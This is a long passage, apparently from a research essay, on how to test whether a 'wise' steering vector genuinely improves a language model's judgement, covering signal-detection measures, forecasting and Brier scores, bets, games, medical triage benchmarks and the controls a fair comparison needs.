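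A shift in answers may also come partly from a preference for one word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, asking, for example, whether using the humidifier would be a mistake. A model that had become readier to act should answer "no" to these questions more often. After training to imitate its steered version, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often under the ordinary wording but 11 points less often under the reversed wordings, so much of the change was a preference for "yes". A test of judgement should therefore ask both whether the woman should wait and whether she should go ahead.

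Sensitivity (d′) and criterion don't separate perfectly in practice. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports on attempts to change models' response bias, including 14 comparisons in which the models' answers were not already nearly all the same. The criterion moved reliably in all 14, and d′ in only 3.

### A frightened building inspector

A shift toward caution can also look like better perception. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used a model to assess buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes. The test included 65 buildings, and the model identified only 10 of the 37 unsafe ones, though it never called a safer building unsafe. Zhou derived a vector for fear from emotional photographs that showed no structural damage, and added it while the model assessed the buildings.

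The steered model identified 28 of the unsafe buildings, raising the share it caught from 27.0% to 75.7%. An overall score that weights the three safety ratings equally rose from 0.382 to 0.556. But the model now called 10 of the other 28 buildings unsafe too, and d′ fell from 1.521 to 1.028. Most of the buildings in the test were unsafe, which favours a vector that makes the model call more buildings unsafe.

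The fall in d′ is uncertain. The formula gives an infinite value when a model makes no false alarms, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a false alarm. With only 28 safer buildings, this correction affects d′ considerably. I also see no reason to prefer the original model in practice, since missing an unsafe building can lead to deaths and an unnecessary closure usually does much less harm. Good judgement here includes setting the right threshold, which cannot be worked out from d′ or c.

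The model first described the damage and then rated the building from that description. The fear vector worked mostly by changing the description. Steering only the description produced 94.4% of the rise in unsafe buildings caught, while steering only the rating produced 5.6%. Zhou also lowered the threshold on the unsteered model's probabilities until that model raised as many alarms as the steered one. Its d′ was then 0.529, about half that of the steered model. Steering was therefore a better way to make this model more cautious than lowering the threshold, although it didn't make the model better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. This was a small test of one model, so the advantage may not hold elsewhere.

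### Changing the state or pushing the answer

Two models can also give the same right answer for different reasons. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 7, and a researcher changes its internal record to 9. The model should then write 11 if told to add 2, and 18 if told to double the total. If the researcher had only pushed the model toward writing "11", it would write 11 in both cases. Changing the next instruction shows whether the model is calculating from the altered total.

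Shih and colleagues ran this kind of test by altering models' internal record of a state they had just written. The models applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other.

When the researchers kept the altered record but changed the next move, the models' answers usually changed to match. The researchers also copied in the activation from another sequence, where the model had then written an answer that was wrong for the current move. The models followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and otherwise repeated that wrong answer. So the edit had mostly given the models a state from which to compute an answer, rather than the answer itself.

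Shih and colleagues then tried a function vector, which is a steering vector made by averaging the outputs of a few attention components while a model does a task. It produced the intended next state 64% of the time in the version of the task where editing the state worked 80% of the time. Despite these similar success rates, the function vector's change was about twice as large as the edit's, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay along the directions that held the state.

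Their experiments on verb tenses and translation are closer to ordinary steering. In these, steering worked only with vectors far larger than the natural change. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked about as well as the right one. In Llama, only the right vector worked, so the effect at least depended on the task.

Shih and colleagues ran another experiment, resembling label capture, in which they assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of cases and Llama in 70%. The effect of steering did not switch labels when the correct answer did, so the vectors were evidently not a general push toward the correct answer.

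These experiments don't show that steering always works this way. Shih and colleagues compared steering with natural activations in only two selected settings. They also added the vectors only at the last token of the prompt, but a model's natural state for a task may be spread over several tokens or layers. Function vectors also represent tasks such as translation, while a "wise" vector would represent a trait.

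An answer can be right even if the model reached it in an unusual way. If a "wise" vector raised d′ on a balanced set of new cases, people would get better advice however it worked. How it works matters more for cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a steered model rightly tells the woman to sell her van as it is when the mechanic expects it to fetch £6,000 once finished. If he raises his estimate to £8,000, finishing the van would leave her with £4,000, which is £500 more than the buyer is offering. The model will change its advice if it works from the figures, but not if the vector has merely pushed it toward selling.

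## Which tasks can show that judgement has improved?

A model that got better at telling when to switch on a humidifier would have a higher d′, but few people would call it wise. Evidence about judgement has to come from harder decisions that still have right answers. Researchers have built such tasks around future events, gambles, games, the purchase of information, medical cases and everyday advice. All have weaknesses. A steered model could score well on some for the wrong reason, and current models already do so well on others that they have no room to improve.

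### Forecasting events after the training data ends

Forecasting comes closest to judgement under uncertainty, because nobody can look up or calculate the answer. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI systems, asked this spring whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a public share sale before 15 March 2026. A forecaster gives a probability, which is scored against what happens.

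The outcome must come after the model's training data ends, since otherwise the model may have memorized it. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes an archive that gives a model only the information published by a chosen date. If a quarter had ended by that date but its GDP estimate hadn't been published, the model doesn't get the estimate. With such an archive, researchers could test a model with and without a "wise" vector on hundreds of past questions, without waiting months for each result.

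Unsteered systems are already very strong at forecasting. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by 20.03 points per question. In spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

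Many of the best bots do much more than query one model. According to its maker, the bot that won in spring searches several news and research services and combines forecasts from many runs. Metaculus also runs plainer bots, which all get the same prompt and a news summary. Only one of these finished in the top 20 of the 173 bots. But *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a plain bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a separate contest with 1,130 people. It was also 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters, so most of them ranked above it.

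The plain bots have instructions to describe what will happen if nothing changes, then one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. This is close to what Johnson and colleagues call scenario flexibility. Their example is Ron, a political consultant who imagines that his candidate has lost and asks what might have caused it. A "wise" vector that only made a model consider such scenarios would add little to these instructions.

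A model may also score well at forecasting without using much judgement of its own. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse on these questions than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, similarly objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to the market will move whenever the market moves. A test of judgement should withhold the price or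 measure how much a forecast improves on it.

Advice also needs conditional forecasts, which are harder to score. The woman with the half-restored van wants to know what it would sell for if she finished it. If she sells it today, nobody will find out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the main things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can handle.

### The Brier score and its three parts

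The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all N questions:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives an example in which the market put an event at 60% and an AI agent put it at 80%. The event happened, so the agent scored (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market scored 0.16. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so they have no reason to overstate or understate their confidence.

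One can split the score into three parts by grouping together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. Suppose group k contains nₖ forecasts of probability pₖ, a share oₖ of its events happened, and a share ō of all events happened. Then

BS = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Calibration error, which many papers call reliability, is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution is high if the forecaster sorts events into groups with different outcomes, such as one where nearly all the events happen and another where almost none do. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

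### How hedging improves the score

Suppose that events happen half the time and that a forecaster picks the right side 80% of the time, whether the event happens or not. If the forecaster says 95% for the events it expects and 5% for the others, its score is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825

The expected events happen 80% of the time and the others 20%. Both rates are 0.3 away from the overall rate of 0.5, so the resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. In the first three rows of the table, the forecaster changes only how sure it sounds.

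| How often it picks the right side | Probability it gives that side | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 82% | 95% | 0.0169 | 0.1024 | 0.25 | 0.1645 |

Moving from 95% to 80% improves the score considerably, although the forecaster picks the same sides as before. Moving to 60% makes the score worse than it was at 95%. In the last row, the forecaster is slightly better at telling which events will happen but is still overconfident, and it scores worse than it could have by hedging alone. Someone choosing between two steering vectors by Brier score would pick the one that taught the model to hedge.

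Steering can change how much a model hedges. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a vector that raised or lowered models' stated confidence roughly in proportion to the steering coefficient. The vector had this effect when the models were only stating their confidence and not solving the problem. If a "wise" vector contained a similar direction, it would probably improve the Brier score of any overconfident model.

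A model's stated confidence can be almost perfectly calibrated and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated with how often they were right. The average gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.27 across models. Adjusting the stated confidence to fit actual accuracy cut the gap to between 0.005 and 0.032. But a right answer still had only a 53% to 60% chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing. No adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence can change that figure.

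A real Brier score can improve while discrimination gets worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked language models about events from prediction markets and gave them nothing but the question. These are the results for Anthropic's Opus:

| | Events before the training data ended | Events after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
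| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus scored better on events it could not have read about (last row), but it was worse at telling apart those that happened and those that didn't, though the margins of error for the two resolution figures overlap slightly. Its score improved because it was better calibrated and because the later events were less evenly split, which makes any set of questions easier. Li and colleagues also found that the Claude models tended to give the same hedged forecasts for new events.

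Only a gain in resolution shows that a model has become better at telling cases apart, but better calibration is useful by itself. Suppose the overconfident forecaster in the worked example says there is a 5% chance that the van will fail its inspection, which would cost £1,000. The woman can avoid the risk by paying £100 for a repair now. At 5%, the expected loss is £50, so she should decline the repair. But when this forecaster says 5%, the event happens 20% of the time, so the expected loss is £200 and she should pay for the repair. A vector that only corrected the 5% to 20% would have improved the advice she got.

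Average scores can also hide skill at foreseeing rare disasters, which people expect of a prudent adviser. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but knows nothing about the rest scores 0.125, which is worse than the score of about 0.10 for one who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the others. The paper recommends also reporting calibration and a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily.

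### Bets and base rates

Bets are easier to score than forecasts, because the right choice follows from the numbers. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gives models a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. The prompt states the gamble's expected value, so maximising average winnings only requires comparing two numbers. Researchers can count the right choices or add up the money that the wrong ones cost.

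For good models, this is too easy. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes figures for how often models gambled when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure option, and when it was worth less:

| Model | Gambled when it was worth more | Gambled when it was worth less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
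| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% |

No vector could improve the first two much. The last two look almost the same on good gambles, and only the bad gambles show that GPT-4o-mini was much worse at telling good from bad. But refusing a good gamble isn't always a mistake, since someone who can't afford to lose may sensibly prefer the sure sum. The question therefore has to state the goal, as the woman did when she said she wanted to end up with as much money as possible.

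Leaving out the probabilities is one way to make bets harder. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) describes questions that show a model 20 or 100 past returns from each option, and the model has to work out the odds from those returns.

In base-rate problems, the model must combine new evidence with how common something is. Suppose that 5% of vans like the woman's have a cracked engine block, and that a test detects 80% of cracked blocks but also flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 vans, the test will flag 40 of the 50 with cracked blocks and 95 of the 950 without. If it flags hers, the chance of a crack is 40 in 135, or about 30%. People who forget the base rate tend to answer 80%. The score is the distance between the model's answer and the correct probability.

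Models that reason before answering can already solve most problems like this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B gave exactly the right probabilities on a simple problem with reasoning on. With reasoning off, it identified the most likely explanation but got the probabilities wrong. A vector that improved its answers with reasoning off might therefore do no more than the thinking vector did in mathematics.

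Researchers can check whether a model's estimates follow from its own assumptions even when nobody knows the true base rate. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares each final estimate with the one implied by the model's stated assumptions. Both models' final estimates were consistently lower than the implied ones. But a model could pass such a test with absurd assumptions if it applied them correctly.

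### Games with numerical moves

Games show how bad a mistake is as well as whether the model made one. In one game from *BehaviorBench* (2026), a bomb is in one of 100 boxes. A player who opens k boxes earns k points, or nothing if the bomb is among them. The average score is k(100 − k)/100, which is highest, at 25 points, when the player opens 50 boxes. Opening 40 boxes lowers the average by only one point, while opening 90 lowers it by 16.

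With an opponent, the best move depends on what the opponent does. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) includes a game between two oil producers. Each barrel costs $6 to produce, and the price in dollars is 30 minus the total number of barrels. If the other producer makes Q barrels, making q barrels earns

q(24 − q − Q)

and the best choice is (24 − Q)/2. If the other makes 6, for example, the best reply is 9, for a profit of $81.

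But the prompt doesn't include the other producer's choice. If both make 8 barrels, each earns $64 and neither could earn more by changing alone. If both make 6, each earns $72. A model that chooses 6 may have miscalculated, or it may be trying to cooperate. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by telling the model what the other producer will make, or by pairing it with a program that follows a known rule. They can then score the model by the share of the best possible profit it earns. Otherwise, the oil game would have the same drawback as the games Sun and Zhang used to study altruism, where no choice was simply correct.

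Another problem with famous games is that a model may know the textbook answer. In the guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The textbook answer is 0. In the two-player version in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), 0 is always a good choice because the lower number always wins. With many players, though, 0 will probably lose if the others average 30, because the winning number is then close to 20. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) disguises the game as a contest about stock-market sentiment or the popularity of a streaming show, and varies the fraction, so a model can't rely as easily on having seen the game before.

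### Paying for information

A wise adviser knows when to find out more and when to stop. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the finished van would fetch £6,000, as the mechanic says, and a 20% chance that a collector would pay £9,500. After the £4,000 of work, finishing would leave the woman with £2,700 on average, so she should take the £3,500. But if a specialist could tell her in advance which price she would get, she would sell in the first case and finish in the second:

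0.8 × £3,500 + 0.2 × £5,500 = £3,900

The specialist's opinion is therefore worth £400 to her, provided the buyer will wait. She should get it if it costs £150 and do without it if it costs £600. A test could include both versions, so that a model that always recommends a second opinion would get one wrong.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) states the general rule. Let Vₜ be the expected value of deciding with the information one already has, Vₜ₊₁ the value after one more purchase, and c the price of that purchase. Buying and then deciding is better if

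(Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ)/c ≥ λ

where λ is the value that each unit of cost must bring in. When both are in pounds, λ is 1.

An example in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) shows that thoroughness can be expensive. Two versions of a model could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. Both soon found an option worth 93.29 and eventually chose it. The untrained version inspected all 14 "to ensure I'm not missing a better option", which cost 134 and left it with −40.71. The trained version stopped after eight inspections, which cost 27, and kept 66.29. Someone who read only the reasoning might well have thought the untrained version more careful.

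Checking one's own work also uses tokens. In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), an agent tried each question twice and searched for information only if its two answers disagreed. Searching less often saved 3,451 tokens per question compared with always searching, but the two attempts used 2,210 of those, and the agent answered slightly fewer questions correctly. At the benchmark's token price, the agent would have done better by searching every time.

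These tasks mostly tell the model what information it can buy and at what price, whereas the woman has to think of asking a specialist herself.

### Professional cases

Some medical tasks require the model to come up with the questions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduces SDBench, which turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The model decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. It is scored on whether the diagnosis is right and how much the tests cost. Experienced physicians got 20% of the cases right, at an average cost of $2,963. A system of cooperating AI agents was about four times as accurate, at a lower average cost.

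A model may have read published cases during training, and journals tend to publish unusual ones. A vector that made a model quicker to suspect rare diseases could raise its score on SDBench while making it a worse adviser to people with ordinary coughs. Recent cases from an ordinary clinic would avoid both problems, but their diagnoses are often less certain.

### Advice scored by what it recommends

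Advice to ordinary people is the task closest to what a "wise" vector is for. One can score it by ignoring the prose and recording only the recommendation. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, did this for OpenAI's consumer health tool. Three physicians assigned each of 60 written cases to one of four levels of urgency, and the tool had to choose a level too. These are its results for cases with a single right answer:

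| Right level | Correct |
|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 48.4% |

One case was a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. The tool flagged the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of not breathing well enough, but then played down the finding. It usually recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two, a delay that could have killed the patient. A judge model could still easily have scored the explanation highly, because it identified the danger and weighed it against reassuring signs.

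The figure for emergencies comes from only two medical situations, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check of textbook emergencies such as strokes, the tool missed none. But the overall pattern is still relevant to wisdom, because the tool did best when a middle option was right. A vector for balance and moderation would push a model further toward middle options, so it would seem to help on any test made up mostly of moderately urgent cases.

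The mix of cases also matters when scores are high. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89.11% for six models. Half of its cases were emergencies, so a rule that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%.

Forcing a model to pick one level also hides how it would advise someone in an open conversation, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* instead lets newer models write freely and counts the responses that give no clear recommendation. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level in 77.3% of responses about respiratory problems and gave no clear recommendation in 1.3%. It recommended too little urgency for 8% of high-risk cases. This scoring would show whether a "wise" vector had turned clear recommendations into general reflections.

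All these studies judge answers against what doctors agreed on rather than what happened to patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either of two neighbouring levels when both were reasonable. This is fairer than insisting on one answer, but it means a model can become much more cautious or much bolder without its score changing.

### What scoring by outcomes leaves out

Johnson and colleagues write, "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom." In their example, Willa's children are arguing bitterly about money, and she persuades them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Her problem has no answer key, because nothing fixes how much money a good relationship between siblings is worth. Some decisions also change the person who makes them. Someone who becomes a parent may be glad of it partly because parenthood has changed what they care about, so asking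 them ten years later doesn't settle whether they chose well.

Researchers can partly score such cases in a few ways. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) treats a recommendation for a family car as good if it meets the buyer's firm requirements, gets the facts about the car right and makes a defensible trade-off among the buyer's other wishes. Only the trade-off is a matter of opinion. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) discusses MoReBench, which scores a model's reasoning about moral dilemmas against human-written lists of considerations. A steered model might score well by mentioning every consideration on the list, even if none of them affected its decision.

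Another way is to look for inconsistency. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presents 240 high-stakes decisions in several wordings. One version might give a treatment a 60% chance of success, and another a 40% chance of not succeeding. These mean the same thing, so the advice should be the same, and one can check this without knowing which advice is right. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that told everyone to wait would also pass.

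Long-run consequences are even harder to measure. Measuring the effects of a single clinic visit already requires a large study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial that gave some clinicians an AI assistant, analysed 9,347 patient encounters. A comparable trial of advice about marriages or careers would take decades, and the model would be obsolete long before the trial ended.

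Written cases also supply the relevant facts, whereas real people often leave them out. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models and 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios. Some of the people could consult one of the models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted them chose it less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than people without them. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. A better adviser would have asked for the rest. A vector that made a model ask the right question could be very valuable, but a test that supplied every fact in advance would not detect this improvement.

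Despite these gaps, a partial test can refute a general claim. The claim that a vector improves a model's judgement is false as stated if the steered model is no better at forecasting, weighing evidence, deciding when to stop searching or recognising an emergency. But the tasks must leave room for improvement. Failing to improve GPT-5-nano's choices between gambles would prove nothing, since the model was already right more than 99% of the time.

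These tasks may leave out the problems that wisdom is for. The vector could help Willa with her children and do nothing for forecasts about share sales, and no score on the tasks above could rule that out. But this is a much narrower claim than the original one, and it needs its own evidence, which a reflective tone can't provide. It also doesn't excuse mistakes on problems that have answers, since part of being wise is noticing when a question, like the woman's about her van, needs only arithmetic.

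## What comparisons and controls does a fair test need?

Even with a good set of test decisions, a "wise" vector can look better than it is. A researcher may try dozens of layers and coefficients and report the combination that scored best by luck. The steered answers may be right more often only because they are longer. A one-line prompt might have improved them as much. The vector may also have made the model worse at something nobody measured.

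### From claim to test

The researcher should start by writing down the claim. For example, it might be that this steering vector makes this model get at least 5 percentage points more of its decisions right and lowers its scores on other abilities by no more than 3 points. The claim should also name the tasks. Otherwise, a researcher who finds no gain on medical cases can try forecasts and then gambles until the score on some task improves by chance.

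The researcher then splits the examples into three parts: one for building the vector, one for choosing the layer and coefficient, and one for the final test. All versions of a situation belong in the same part. If the researcher chose the coefficient partly using an example about selling a van to a buyer who will wait a week, the same example with a buyer who leaves tonight isn't really a new case.

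Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, followed this procedure to steer four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights toward and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for immediate reward. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test. Raj chose the layer first, then the coefficient, and kept both even if they failed the final test.

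Freezing the settings matters because a search can pick a setting that did well only by luck. Raj's main search for each behaviour covered nine layers and eight nonzero coefficients, 72 settings in all. Suppose someone runs such a search for wisdom on 100 decisions. Every setting changes about 18 of them, and each change is as likely to break a right decision as to fix a wrong one, so no setting improves the model's judgement. If the settings' results were independent, the best would still gain about 10 decisions by luck. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the gain would be smaller than that. It could still easily exceed the 5 points in the claim, and it would disappear on new decisions.

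Raj's effects on behaviour hardly shrank on new data. Steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 in the final test. Luck matters less when the true effect is large, as it often is for tendencies like these. An improvement in judgement will probably be smaller, so researchers would need to test more decisions to detect it.

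Researchers should choose the steering settings by how many decisions the model gets right, since choosing by trait score would favour the settings that make its answers sound wisest. The test should include some decisions that the model already gets right by doing the opposite of what the vector steers it towards, as in cross-rule transfer.

### What each comparison rules out

Every condition in the final test should answer the same decisions.

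| Compared with | If the "wise" vector does better, this can't be the whole explanation |
|---|---|
| No steering | The model would have decided just as well anyway |
| A plain prompt asking for good judgement | Asking would have worked just as well |
| Random vectors of equal size | Any disturbance of this size helps |
| A vector for register alone | A reflective manner is enough |
| A longer answer without steering | Writing more is enough |

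**No steering.** If the model picks its words with some randomness, its decisions will vary from run to run even without a steering vector. Running the unsteered model twice shows how many decisions change because of this randomness alone.

A fair test compares the "wise" vector with random vectors. In Kelkar and colleagues' test of Qwen, random vectors had almost as much effect as the role vectors. One random vector isn't enough, because it might help or harm by chance. Raj used 20 for each setting. If a "wise" vector were no better than random, it would beat all 20 only about once in 21 tests.

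Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees, because some directions have little effect on its output. Raj therefore made a second set of random vectors, scaled to change the model's next-word predictions on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The average effect on behaviour was close to zero for both sets.

A third set came from shuffling the labels on the contrastive pairs before averaging, then scaling the result up to the original length. These vectors also had almost no effect on average, but the real vector clearly beat them in only 72.5% of settings. The shuffling probably left slightly more of the trait on one side by chance, and the scaling magnified that difference. Shuffled vectors are therefore a less reliable no-effect baseline than random ones.

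One control is a register vector, which researchers can take from the crossed design. They should set its coefficient so that a judge rates its answers as wise as those from the "wise" vector. If both vectors improve decisions equally, the improvement comes from register. That could happen, since words like "wait" can lead a model to check its answer. If only the "wise" vector improves decisions, it contains something besides register.

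In Liu and Honavar's experiment, the most accurate steered answers were more than three times as long as the unsteered ones. To test whether the extra length explains a gain, researchers can tell the unsteered model to keep working until it has written about as much as the steered one.

Prompt length may also matter. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave expert personas to two models trained to reason by distillation. Every persona raised the models' scores on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it suited the question. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the added text, which seems to have made the models reason for longer. A control prompt should therefore be about as long as the prompt it is compared with.

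A vector that works only by making the model write more can still improve its advice. But then an instruction to take more time would do the same, and there would be no reason to think the vector had made the model wiser.

### Prompting as a rival

The plain prompt is the most important comparison in practice, because anyone can write one. It might tell the model to predict the results of each option and recommend the one that best serves the person's goal. Researchers should try several prompts on the data they use to choose the steering settings, because it would be unfair to test 72 settings for the vector and only one prompt.

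*AxBench* (2025) concludes that steering was still "far behind" simple prompting and fine-tuning. In this benchmark, a model has to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests, and the score runs from 0 to 2. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, compare earlier results with those of vectors they trained on example answers:

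| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not reported |
| Best trained vector | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Difference of means, the usual way to compute a steering vector, scored less than half as high as the prompt. The best trained vectors beat the prompt in two of the three models, so *AxBench*'s finding that prompting outperforms steering no longer holds for every kind of steering.

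In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the two Gemma models and also measured the damage to fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and other qualities. No steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their prompts did without causing more damage overall. On the smaller model, difference-of-means steering produced about a third of the prompt's gain in expressing the concept but reduced the relevance of answers more than twice as much. The overall comparison weights eleven kinds of damage equally, which may not suit every use.

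These benchmarks measure how well a method introduces a topic, so they don't show that prompting would also work best for decisions. Evidence on expert prompts suggests that prompting might not help much there. By the modest standard in *Principled Personas* (2025), a persona with relevant expertise should do at least as well as no persona. Hu and colleagues' expert personas failed this standard on MMLU, where accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. But long personas raised the ratings of open-ended answers in five of eight categories, including writing and role play.

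In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. With the best method of choosing a role, the rating for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took tasks from real conversations and compared models' answers with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. The role raised the rating for depth in seven of eight models. In all eight, it lowered the share of answers that obeyed every explicit rule, such as a ban on commas, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

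Ji and colleagues also checked whether length explained their results. After they adjusted for it, the gain in depth remained, but a small rise in unsupported details disappeared. The roles had apparently made the models write more, which left more room for such details.

Telling a model to be an expert can make its answers seem deeper without making them more accurate, which is what critics expect a "wise" steering vector to do. A prompt with only the instruction "answer as a wise adviser" may be a weak comparison for the same reason. A fair test should also include a prompt with specific steps, such as comparing the outcomes of each option.

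### Limits on lost abilities

A vector that improves some decisions may make the model worse at other things. Raj set a limit on this damage before choosing each coefficient. The limits were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense. For each benchmark, Raj calculated a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, and allowed a coefficient only if the lower end of every interval stayed within the limit. Raj then chose the allowed coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour, or zero if no other was both useful and allowed.

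There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering. A setting passed the final test if, on new questions, it still had its intended effect and stayed within the budget.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero coefficient | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect on behaviour, so nearly all the failures came from the limit on damage. Some of the settings that failed may have been harmless. Suppose that steering changes 46 of 1,500 answers, fixing 23 and breaking 23. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of the interval is about 0.9 points below zero. Even a small measured drop in accuracy would then fail the 1-point budget, so a strict budget needs a very large test.

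The budget also protects only the abilities that the researcher measures. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on school mathematics, which was not among the protected benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average. With only 64 questions per setting, the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average drop is a serious concern for anyone who wants a model to compare the costs of repairing and selling a van.

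Bao and colleagues found a far greater loss. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of school mathematics problems without steering, 93% with a prompt that introduced a concept, and about 7% with a vector added throughout the text. Adding a trained vector to only four tokens of the prompt kept accuracy at 78% to 79%. Part of the loss comes from the task, since the model has to work an unrelated concept into its solution.

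The most effective method isn't always the least harmful. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed coefficient for each method in tests of control, general abilities and robustness to changes in the prompt. Steering Gemma 7B toward refusal raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.42 to 0.58 with a difference of means and to 0.64 with inference-time intervention. But only the difference of means passed the test of general abilities. This was true of all four models compared on refusal, and no combination of model and method passed all three tests.

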